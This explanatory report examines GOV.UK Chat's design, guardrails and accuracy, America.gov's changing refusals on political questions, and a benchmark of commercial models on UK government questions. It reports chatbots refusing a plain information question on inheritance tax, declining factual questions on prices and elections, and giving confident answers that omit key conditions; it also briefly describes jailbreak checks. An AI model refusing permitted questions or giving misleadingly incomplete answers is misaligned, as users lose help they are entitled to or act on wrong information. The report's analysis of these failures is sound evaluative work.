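GOV.UK Chat is the UK government's generative chatbot for questions about tax, benefits, driving, visas and other subjects covered on GOV.UK, the government's main website. A language model writes the answers, but the software sorts questions into fixed categories, refuses to answer some of the questions and checks each answer before the user sees it. In the government's own tests, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions it should have been able to answer, and assessors rated 90% of answers accurate. Outside testers have since found a wrong answer about capital gains tax and other answers that left out important conditions.

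### From prototype to public release

The Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, built a first prototype in 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model behind New York's MyCity chatbot. It tested the prototype internally, then with a dozen users, and then with 1,000 invited people. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. But experts who checked a sample of answers found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires. A few contained hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team kept working on the chatbot and did not release it to the public for more than two years.

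| Stage | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | 1,000 invited | No figure |
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 |
| First weeks in the GOV.UK app, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

Over this period the team switched from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) attributes the improvement to both its data scientists and better models, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

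The government released the chatbot in the GOV.UK app without publicity in March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). People asked it about 300 questions a day in the seven weeks before the official launch. The app had 563,000 registered users at the official launch, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so fewer than 2% of them had tried the chatbot. The government hopes it will relieve helplines, some of which take around 100,000 calls a day, and cites research suggesting that it could answer up to half of callers' questions. It would need far more users to noticeably reduce demand on the helplines.

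The Government Digital Service planned to start with the GOV.UK app and then make the chatbot more widely available (*GOV.UK has entered the chat*, 2025). In July 2026 people could still use it only in the app (Tax Adviser, *The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026), so they needed a smartphone and a government login.

### How the chatbot handles a question

The Government Digital Service explains most of the design in two documents. Its data scientists wrote *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), published on GOV.UK, is the chatbot's algorithmic transparency record, a public description of how a government body uses an algorithm.

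**Preparing the pages.** GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. Software removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are unsuitable for a chatbot. This leaves about 100,000 pages according to the record, or 80,000 according to the launch announcement. The software then splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps its headings and a description of its page, because a sentence such as "You must do this within 21 days" means little without them. The 2023 prototype worked with whole pages and sometimes failed because a page was too long.

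Whenever staff publish or change a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the chatbot's collection. The Government Digital Service chose this method because it is almost instant, while the alternative could have left the collection days out of date (*Pilot Technical Architecture*, 2024). The chatbot can still give outdated advice if the published page is itself out of date.

**Checking the question.** The software first looks for patterns that suggest personal data. For example, it treats 16 digits in a row as a payment card number and rejects the question. A language model then checks for jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response.

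**Choosing a strategy.** Next, the router uses a language model to decide what kind of message the user has sent and pick a response strategy from a list that staff wrote. "Hi, how are you?" counts as a greeting. Other messages may be requests for advice or questions that GOV.UK can answer. The model cannot add a strategy to the list. This step closely resembles a scripted chatbot that uses a language model to choose an intent, except that one of the options is to write a new answer.

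The chatbot can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. The team added this after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they phrased their questions.

**Finding passages.** For a question that GOV.UK can answer, the software searches for passages with a similar meaning. It then re-ranks the results using weights staff have assigned to each type of document. For example, a three-year-old announcement about the minimum wage might match a user's question as closely as the current guidance does, but the weights should move the guidance to the top.

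**Writing the answer.** Claude receives the passages with instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and ignore what it learned in training. Alaska's chatbot had a similar restriction and still recommended a law school that did not exist, so the instruction does not guarantee that an answer will stick to the guidance. Claude must also cite the passages it uses, and the user sees links to the pages they come from. If GOV.UK covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant guidance.

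The model also takes earlier messages into account. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guide, recommends clearing the conversation before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate. Canada's AI Answers deals with the same problem by ending each conversation after three questions, so it does not rely on users reading a guide.

**Checking the answer.** A language model then compares the finished answer with a numbered list of rules. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal among the things the rules exclude. If the answer breaks any rules, the model returns their numbers and the user gets a message instead of the answer. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) says the team chose to check all the rules at once because separate checks would be slower and more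 expensive. It also warns that false alarms would block good answers.

GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. The team is considering showing the first words while the model generates the rest, which users liked in tests. This would require redesigning the final check, which currently runs on the whole answer before the user sees any of it. For official advice the wait seems worthwhile, because withdrawing an answer does little good once someone has read its first sentence.

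### Which steps are scripted

| Step | What controls it | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-data check | Fixed patterns | Scripted |
| Jailbreak check | A language model's pass or fail | Scripted, with a model as the classifier |
| Router | A language model's choice from a set list | Scripted, with a model as the classifier |
| Search and re-ranking | Similarity of meaning, adjusted by staff's weights | Generative |
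| Writing | A language model, following instructions | Generative |
| Answer check | A language model applying staff's rules | Scripted, with a model as the classifier |

The scripted steps control whether the model may answer and whether the user sees the answer, but not how it is worded. An answer can therefore pass every check without anyone having approved its content.

The Government Digital Service has given up one useful feature of scripted chatbots, the ability to correct a single answer. Because GOV.UK Chat covers so many subjects, the team rules out fixes aimed at specific questions and requires every improvement to work across the whole system. If the source page caused a wrong answer, staff can correct the page. Otherwise they have to change the search or the model's instructions and make sure that other answers don't get worse. Singapore's VICA platform lets agencies override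 the model with their own answer. GOV.UK could probably manage a few dozen overrides for common, high-stakes questions too, although staff would need to update each one when the rules changed.

Outsiders can inspect much of this design but not the instructions to the model. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the code would be public but the instructions would stay private, because testing had shown that publishing the instructions would give attackers a significant advantage. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents anyone outside government from seeing, for example, how the instructions define "advice".

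The team counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots and reports that the safeguards stopped all of them. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the team could count only the attempts it noticed. The transparency record states that a future attempt may succeed.

### What 90% accuracy means

The two main results are easier to understand together. Suppose people ask 1,000 in-scope questions, and assume that the 90% applies only to questions the chatbot answers:

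- 792 people get an accurate answer
- 88 get an answer that is not fully accurate
- 120 get no answer

If the 90% accuracy figure covers only answered questions, about one person in five would leave without a fully accurate answer. That assumption seems safe, because only 88% of in-scope questions received any answer, so 90% of them cannot have received an accurate one. But the Government Digital Service does not state it, and the two figures may come from different sets of questions.

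Assessors rate an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK, and many of the answers that failed answered only part of the question. The 90% score is therefore more impressive than the same score on a looser test. GOV.UK's standard may be closer to Canada's measure of "fully correct and useful" answers than to its measure of accuracy, so the higher accuracy scores of Canada's AI Answers do not show that it is the better chatbot.

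The 88 inaccurate answers could differ greatly in how much harm they do. An answer that states it covers only part of the question is fairly safe, because the user knows to look further, but one that leaves out a condition without indicating it may be worse than no answer. The published figures don't separate these two kinds of answer.

The team could do so, because it measures factual precision and factual recall separately. Precision usually means the share of the facts in an answer that are correct, and recall means the share of the facts in an ideal answer that the chatbot included. If an ideal answer contains five facts and the chatbot gives only four of them, all correctly, precision is 100% and recall is 80%. Publishing both scores would show how much of the problem is omission, but a simple recall score would be the same whether the missing fact was a phone number or the income limit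 for a benefit.

The team reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot, which would be enough to measure accuracy to within about two percentage points. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern compared with who judged the answers and how. The team used a mixture of subject experts and automated tools, but does not report how many answers each assessed or how often they disagreed. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that the assessment included "independent evaluation", but did not name the evaluator or give a result.

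Greater accuracy does not seem to have made users much happier and, as in Canada, their ratings are a poor guide to whether the answers are right. In the app pilot's follow-up survey, 73% of people found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. Only 45 people responded, so the true share who found it useful could be between about 59% and 84%.

The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions. A later section examines this comparison using a benchmark called CitizenQuery. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* quotes Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, as telling The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The research methods listed for the two pilots do not include a test of human agents, though his claim may be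 true, given how badly Canadian tax agents did on some general questions.

### Wrong and incomplete answers about tax

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance, tested the chatbot in May 2026 with common tax questions. The chatbot answered some of them well. When the testers asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant they had to file a tax return, it correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors might still require a return.

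The testers asked whether capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot wrongly answered that it would not. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, as the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains. If the owner bought the house for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, there is a gain of £100,000 even though the sister paid nothing. Some owners would still owe no tax, for example because the house had always been their main home, but the chatbot did not limit its answer to them.

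One possible cause is that the search found the rule for married couples, who can usually give each other assets without paying this tax, and the model applied it to the wrong relative. The published account does not include the full answer or its links, so this is a guess.

The second example is an omission. The testers told the chatbot that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to return their heating payment. They meant the winter fuel payment, which the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), takes back from pensioners whose total taxable income is over £35,000. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." Whether that is true depends on a fact that the question leaves out:

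| Pension | Other taxable income | Total | Does the person have to give it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £33,000 | £0 | £33,000 | No |
| £33,000 | £1,500 | £34,500 | No |
| £33,000 | £2,500 | £35,500 | Yes |

A pensioner with £2,500 in taxable rent or interest would therefore get the wrong answer. The chatbot then suggested checking whether their income was over the threshold and linked to the right page. But someone who reads "No" may stop there, and someone who reads on may compare £33,000 with £35,000 and conclude that they are below the threshold. A better first sentence, nearly as short and true for everyone, would be "Only if your total taxable income, including your pension, is over £35,000."

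Clarifying questions might not have helped, because the chatbot asks them when a question is ambiguous, and this one was clear but incomplete. It was like a question from the daughter in the Alaska example that doesn't mention her mother owned a house. To ask about other income, the chatbot would have to recognise from the guidance that the answer depended on it. The Government Digital Service's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* suggests improving this by explicitly telling the model to work out the need behind a question. Here, the person needs to know whether they will get a bill, which depends on all of their income.

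The consumer organisation Which? found more omissions when it asked about rental income. The chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the limits for reporting rent and the deadline for registering. It did not mention that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their expenses. A landlord with £9,000 in rent and £3,000 of allowable expenses would have a taxable amount of £8,000 with the allowance or £6,000 with the expenses. A landlord who read only the chatbot's answer might subtract both and declare £5,000.

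The same answer also left out Making Tax Digital, a set of reporting rules that began in April 2026 for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000. The chatbot described these rules in detail, with the thresholds and dates, but only when the tester asked about them directly.

None of these omissions involves an invented fact, and the links probably led to pages that stated the missing conditions. A guardrail that looks for political statements or personal data would not catch these omissions. A check for omissions would have to compare the answer with the source page and identify which missing conditions could change the result for this user. That is much harder than checking whether a sum of money appears in an official record, as the guardrail in Tlaxcala does.

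Like the journalists' tests in New York, these tests were too selective to establish an error rate. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group says only that its results suggested lower accuracy on tax than the official 90%, and acknowledges that its sample was much smaller. Lower accuracy on tax is plausible, since tax rules have many conditions and the 90% is an average across all topics. It would also affect many users, because tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the release. Publishing accuracy figures for each topic would show whether answers on tax are less accurate.

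The chatbot's sources may also limit its tax answers. It draws on general guidance but not on HMRC's manuals, which explain tax rules in much more detail. For that reason, ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from a professional body for accountants, cautions that the chatbot may not be suitable for more complex questions. Adding the manuals could fill some gaps, but the many extra technical passages could also make it harder for the search to find the right one. The manuals might not have helped with the questions above, which concern basic rules.

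### Refusing requests for advice

The Government Digital Service says the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". To enforce this, the router can identify a request for advice before the model writes anything, and the final check can block an answer that contains advice.

The Which? tester seems to have encountered both. She asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice" and "I can't answer that", which probably came from the router. On the third attempt, she was told that the response did not meet the chatbot's content guidelines and might be unclear or misleading, or might be professional advice. This suggests that the model had written an answer and the final check had rejected it. She then asked, "How do I reduce the value of my estate for inheritance tax purposes?" and still got no answer.

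The refusal is understandable, because a government chatbot that recommends ways to pay less tax could get people into trouble. But under the distinction Alaska's courts use, a question that begins "How do I" is usually a request for information. The chatbot could have explained that gifts made more than seven years before death are usually free of inheritance tax, without telling her to give anything away. GOV.UK publishes this rule, and she could find it there with an ordinary search.

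The filters made the opposite error with the winter fuel question. They let through the answer "You do not need to give back your winter fuel payment", which applies the rules to one person's situation and states the outcome. That is closer to advice than a list of inheritance tax rules would be. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that the filters may respond more to how a question sounds than to the harm a wrong answer could do.

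The government's publicity makes the boundary harder to understand. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), the launch announcement, lists "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among the questions the chatbot can handle. Answering the second half requires a judgement about one person. According to the announcement, the chatbot will respond to such questions with information and links to tools such as a benefits eligibility checker. This leaves the most difficult part of the question to a scripted tool, which is sensible because the checker can collect every fact it needs in a fixed order.

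The chatbot also offers no translation, although its model can translate. Which? reports that the government cannot yet guarantee the accuracy of translated answers. Leaving out translation avoids one source of error but gives less help to people who don't read English well. Canada's AI Answers, by contrast, accepts questions in other languages and translates them.

### Trust in the GOV.UK name

People may be less likely to check an answer that comes from the government. In 2023, the team noticed that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs found in later research. Some people thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Some thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, and some thought they could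 spot any mistake.

New York's mayor made the first of these errors when he promised accurate answers because the sources were official. The third may be the most dangerous, because even users who know the chatbot makes mistakes may see no reason to open the links. For example, the answer "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" looks plausible to someone who doesn't know the rule.

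The team first put warnings on the start page and then on a separate page, but neither worked well enough. It then showed them as a series of messages in the chat, which users had to read and respond to before asking a question. The messages explained what hallucination is and presented it as a problem with all generative AI, so that people would not take it for a temporary fault in this chatbot. Afterwards, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than before, although the team had changed the wording of the question it asked them.

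More than a fifth of participants still did not understand the risk. If the same were true of the public, about 18 of the 88 inaccurate answers per 1,000 questions would go to people who did not know the chatbot could be wrong. The real number could be higher, because people pay more attention to warnings in a research session than when they are in a hurry.

The app shows new users three short screens about the chatbot's purpose, the possibility of mistakes and the use of conversation data (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, August 2026). People are more likely to read a short warning, but the team has not reported whether they understand this version as well as the longer one. The team did report that users found the chatbot more capable than they had expected from a government, which could lead people to trust its answers too much.

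Under each answer, the chatbot lists the GOV.UK pages it used. The developers first added this list to see what the search had found, and kept it when they saw that users valued the links too. How much the links help depends on how many people open them. The team may know this from the 4,764 user journeys it analysed in the web pilot, but its summary of the results does not give the number.

Other people trust the chatbot too little to use it. Big Issue describes people who are wary of new technology and fear that what they type could affect their benefits. A warning about mistakes will not reassure them, and better accuracy may not either, because they worry about how the government will use their data. The software blocks phone numbers and email addresses, but it stores questions and answers for 12 months.

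Those records could help someone who received a wrong answer, because the government could see exactly what the chatbot told them. In Canada, by contrast, the tax agency tells users that it does not keep their chats. The launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat promises "clear, reliable answers", but the terms of use (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025) make users responsible for checking that the answers are accurate. A later section discusses whether taxpayers who relied on an answer have any protection. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises people to take screenshots.

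## America.gov: an official chatbot whose sources are disputed

On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a website with a generative chatbot for questions about the US federal government, and promised answers "only from official government sources". On its first day the chatbot used official records to contradict several of President Trump's claims, including his false claim that he won the 2020 election. It also began refusing some political questions. Many scientists and doctors reject some of the health information that federal agencies now publish, so answers that match official sources can still be wrong.

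### What the site promises

The National Design Studio, a White House team, built the site, and the General Services Administration, which handles buildings, purchasing and technology for other federal agencies, operates it. Trump created the studio in August 2025 to improve the "usability and aesthetics" of federal services, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who led the project, says America.gov uses Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, notes that the site doesn't prominently name its models. Gemini and Grok each include many models of very different ability, so the names alone are little help in predicting how accurate the answers will be.

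America.gov claims to turn "29,000 websites into one" and to link every answer to its original sources. Unlike GOV.UK Chat, which uses pages from a single website, it has to combine the work of many agencies, which can disagree with one another. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) lists benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility among the subjects the site covers. People can type, speak or upload a PDF without an account.

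The site's FAQ excludes "campaign or party information". But the White House said in a press release that Americans could "ask any question" and get an up-to-date answer. Within hours, the chatbot refused a question about grocery prices, which would surprise someone who had read only the press release.

### Answers that contradicted the president

In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) compared the chatbot's answers with claims Trump had made in the previous two months. Trump had said that Americans now pay the lowest prices in the world for prescription drugs, but the chatbot replied that official data did not show this. Trump had also said that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under President Biden. Legum cited 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, a procedure for family farmers. That figure covers one year and one type of bankruptcy, but even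 four such years would total only about 560.

Some of these answers later changed. The table combines Legum's tests with those in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP published in The Straits Times.

| Question | 29 September | 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Was there widespread fraud in the 2020 election? | Federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome" | "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections" |
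| Have grocery prices fallen sharply since Biden left office? | Morning: no, with official price data. Afternoon: refused. Evening: answered such questions again | No result reported |
| Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No result reported | No, with official price data |

The chatbot started declining some political questions earlier than the election example suggests. Scribner's article, dated the day of the launch, already mentions these refusals.

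These reports document what the chatbot displayed but not why it changed. Legum's statement that the chatbot "was censored" is an inference. The Straits Times says it is unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings to protect the president. The White House said only that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information.

The refusals seem more likely to come from some deliberate change than from chance, because the one about past elections is worded like a rule and three news outlets saw refusals. Someone may have added an instruction about political questions, or the developers may have switched on a filter that blocked too much and then loosened it. The filter would explain why questions about grocery prices failed in the afternoon and worked again by evening. Chance is still possible, since New York's chatbot also varied its answers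 to the same question.

Testers could easily have ruled out chance by asking the election question five times on each day. If they had got five answers on the first day and five refusals on the second, the probability of that split arising by chance would be below 1%. The result still wouldn't show who ordered the change, or whether they wanted to shield Trump or just keep a government service out of party politics. The chatbot went on contradicting Trump about inflation, which is evidence against a blanket order to stop correcting him.

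### Gounder's 37 health questions

Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 health questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. She found that it got some right and some wrong, as she reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published on 30 September 2026.

A set of 37 questions is too small to give a precise score. Federal health officials also disagree with most medical experts about vaccines and autism, so a score on those subjects would not apply to questions on other subjects, such as passports.

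If the chatbot gives a wrong health answer, it may have misreported an official page, or it may have accurately repeated a page that was wrong.

| | The official page is right | The official page is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot repeats the page** | Right answer | Wrong answer, although it is grounded |
| **The chatbot contradicts the page** | Wrong answer | Possibly a right answer, from the model's training |

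Checking an answer against its source does not help when the source is wrong, as with the outdated pages behind Canada's AI Answers. The check could even do harm by blocking a true answer that the page did not support. Anyone marking a test like Gounder's has to compare each answer with both the cited page and the medical evidence to tell whether the developers or the agency should fix a mistake.

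In one of the answers Legum collected, the chatbot used official material well. At an August event with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump had claimed that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. The chatbot explained that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issues guidance for clinicians and does not impose such a requirement. It added that combined vaccines require fewer injections than the number of diseases they cover.

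Gounder points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". But a second opinion is useful because it comes from somebody else, and a patient who doubts what Kennedy's department says about a vaccine is likely to get that same department's answer from America.gov.

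The format may also make people less sceptical. *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites research suggesting that people may trust conversational AI more, and that attributing a false claim to an authoritative source can make people more willing to share it. A government chatbot that cites a government agency combines a conversational format with an authoritative source.

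### A disputed page on vaccines and autism

A CDC page about vaccines and autism shows how a chatbot could mislead people even when its answer matches an official source. In November 2025 the agency revised the page to suggest that vaccines might cause autism. Scientists told Scientific American, in *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties*, that no evidence supports the claim. KFF Health News reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. confirmed he had ordered the change.

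In a statement to CBS News, Kennedy's department called the revision a "common-sense update" and argued that studies "have not definitively ruled out potential associations". That is a weak argument, because no study can rule out every possible link. Researchers can show that any effect must be too small to detect in large groups of children, and KION, a California television station, reports that many well-conducted studies have found no relationship.

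The revised page also contradicts itself. According to KION, its main heading still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. A footnote says the heading remains only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Lower down, the page says that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim.

A person who opens the page can see the heading, the asterisk and the text together, but a RAG chatbot usually works with separate passages. One parent might therefore read that vaccines do not cause autism, and another that studies have not ruled out a link. Both answers would be grounded and link to the same CDC page, but they might leave out the footnote.

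A scripted chatbot has the same weakness. If staff had copied the revised text into an approved answer, every parent would get it word for word. Requiring specialists to approve answers doesn't prevent this if an official can overrule or bypass them. *What the CDC’s Vaccine Language Shift Reveals About Pseudoscience*, an article on Gounder's website, reports that the CDC's own vaccine and autism experts "weren't in the loop" on the change.

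### How a change of official line leaves a trace

According to Scientific American, the CDC "quietly" revised its page, but people noticed within days because they could compare the old and new text. On 23 November, Larson (2025), a researcher with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, sent the government a complaint that demanded the page's removal and quoted it claim by claim, which is possible only when the text is fixed.

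Fixed wording also revealed a smaller change on RealFood.gov, a federal nutrition website with its own chatbot. The site had invited people to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". Administrators replaced "Grok" with "AI" after a reporter asked about this, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*.

A change to a generative chatbot's instructions is much harder to see than a change to a scripted chatbot's answers. Suppose a developer adds one sentence, "Do not discuss past elections." The generative chatbot might then refuse to say whether there was fraud in 2020, who won in 2016, how many people voted in Ohio in 2022 and where to find certified results. In a scripted chatbot, staff would have to edit or remove each of those approved answers, and anyone who had saved the old ones could list the differences. With the generative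 chatbot, people outside the project would see only a refusal, not the new instruction, and could not be sure that the next person would get a refusal too.

Scripts don't guarantee a clear record, however. When Tessa advised people to choose healthy snacks over chips, its vendor said the text was prewritten, but its designers did not recognise it. The public sees a scripted answer only by asking a question that triggers it, so a deployer that keeps no old versions can change a script almost as quietly as it could change a model's instructions.

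The instructions to a model are also text, so a government could keep every version and show them to an auditor. The Government Digital Service keeps GOV.UK Chat's instructions private because publishing them would help attackers, but a dated public list of subjects a chatbot refuses to discuss would reveal much less. Outsiders can build a partial record by asking the same 50 questions several times a week and saving the answers. This would show most large changes within days, but not the reasons for them.

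### Who decides what the chatbot may discuss

A government has good reason to limit what its chatbot discusses, because a chatbot that will discuss anything can embarrass a public body or put people at risk. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reports that the chatbot on RealFood.gov also answered a question about the most nutritious human body part to eat. GOV.UK Chat blocks political rhetoric, and Alaska's court chatbot is meant to deal only with probate.

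An administration that lets its chatbot comment on elections could also instruct it to praise the president or repeat his claims. People who enjoyed seeing America.gov correct Trump might object to a chatbot that argued his case in the government's name. A rule limiting the chatbot to services and published facts would protect the public from both kinds of commentary.

Critics object that the chatbot refused questions about published facts. Official statistics cover grocery prices, and Legum argues that refusing to report them made the site "much less useful". A limit on scope is also hard to defend as neutral if it appears only after the answers have embarrassed the president. The site's promise that "third parties" never influence the accuracy of its answers does not cover the government, which critics suspect of influencing them.

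Testers could check whether such a rule is neutral by asking questions in pairs. If the chatbot declines to discuss who won in 2020, it should also decline to discuss who won in 2016. If it reports how much grocery prices rose under Biden, it should also report how much they have risen since. A rule would pass if the government published it in advance and applied it by subject, but not if it blocked only the answers unwelcome to the president, even if each refusal sounded reasonable by itself.

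### Benefits, taxes and the next version

Most people will probably need America.gov for practical matters, such as replacing a Social Security card or comparing plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people. Legum and AFP mostly tested it on politics and the president's claims, so their results show little about how well it handles these tasks. A question about Medicare plans is harder to answer correctly than one about grocery prices, since the answer may have to account for a person's income, existing insurance and enrolment dates.

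The site invites people to supply such details. "The more specific you get, the better we answer", it says, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances." Yet when Scribner chose one of the site's suggested questions, "How can I invest in my child's future?", the chatbot first said it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then described some common approaches, including Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children.

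The second part of that reply is reasonable, because listing the options is information, not advice. But the more personal details someone provides, the more the answer will sound like a judgement on their case. Suppose a woman uploads a letter about an overpaid benefit and asks whether she has to repay it. A general explanation of the rules would make little use of her letter, while a "yes" or "no" could be wrong because of something she left out, just as GOV.UK Chat's answer about the winter fuel payment took no account of income the user hadn't mentioned.

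The chatbot's mistakes could soon matter more. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order at the launch requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site. By early 2027, the site is supposed to let people complete forms, applications and renewals in one place. At present, someone who gets a wrong answer about eligibility still has to apply through the agency's website or office, and may find the right rule there. If they can apply through America.gov, they may miss the error.

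## How accurately general-purpose models answer questions about government

When an official chatbot won't answer a question, people can ask a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini instead. In September 2025, about half of 4,189 UK adults surveyed said they used AI to search for information, according to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*. The harm from that refusal therefore depends partly on how good the commercial assistant's answer is. Tests suggest these assistants answer most questions about government fairly well, but a minority of their answers are badly wrong, and some models almost never decline to answer when they lack the information.

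### CitizenQuery-UK

The largest of these tests is CitizenQuery-UK, built by the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, and researchers in the United States. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*) collected the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions and answers about each page, producing 22,066 pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits, childcare and tax. They based the style of the questions on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit, and gave each question an imaginary asker with an age, a region and an income.

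They then tested 11 models. Seven of them answered 7,355 of the questions, but the four ChatGPT models answered only 500. The models could not search the web or read the GOV.UK pages, so they answered only from their training.

To score an answer, a language model splits it into single claims and checks each one against the expected answer, which the software has already split into facts in the same way. K is the number of facts in the expected answer. The score, F1@K, combines two measures:

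- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- recall = supported claims ÷ K, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Take the resident of the invented town who is moving in with a partner. Suppose the expected answer contains four facts: she must report her new address, she has 21 days, she must use a form, and her partner must cancel the single-person discount. An assistant gives the first three and adds three tips about redirecting post. It has made six claims, and the expected answer supports three of them:

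- precision = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50
- recall = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75
- F1@K = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.60

The tips lower the score even if they are true, because the expected answer doesn't mention them.

The formula also counts supported claims rather than the expected facts that the answer covers, which is a weakness when judging official advice. If the assistant repeated the deadline as "You have three weeks", four of its seven claims would be supported. Recall would rise to 1 and the score to 0.73, but the answer would still omit the discount. A high F1@K is therefore weak evidence that an answer is complete.

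### High averages and some very poor answers

The table shows six of the 11 models, tested without example answers to imitate. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the expected answer.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Extra claims | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
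| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 6.6 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

All 11 means were between 0.75 and 0.87, but scores varied widely from question to question. For example, the published spread of ChatGPT 5.2's scores implies that at least three-quarters of its answers scored 0.85 or more. Since its mean was only 0.81, the worst quarter must have averaged less than 0.5. Users can't easily tell whether they have received one of these poor answers.

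Some of the errors could cost people money. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered that a court order was essential to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could lead a parent to go to court unnecessarily. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland.

The high scores are also hard to reconcile with the long answers. Suppose an expected answer has eight facts and Claude 4.5 Haiku makes 25 claims. To score 0.92, about 21 of those claims would need support from the eight facts. Either many of the claims overlapped or the model that judged them was lenient. Majithia and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found little overlap, which makes leniency more likely. However, they also found that the model's judgments mostly matched people's.

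### Models that almost always answer

No model in the main test declined more than 1.4% of the questions, while GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. The true rates for the commercial models may be lower than published, because the software that detects refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150. The software did not count an answer with a disclaimer, such as advice to consult an expert, as a refusal.

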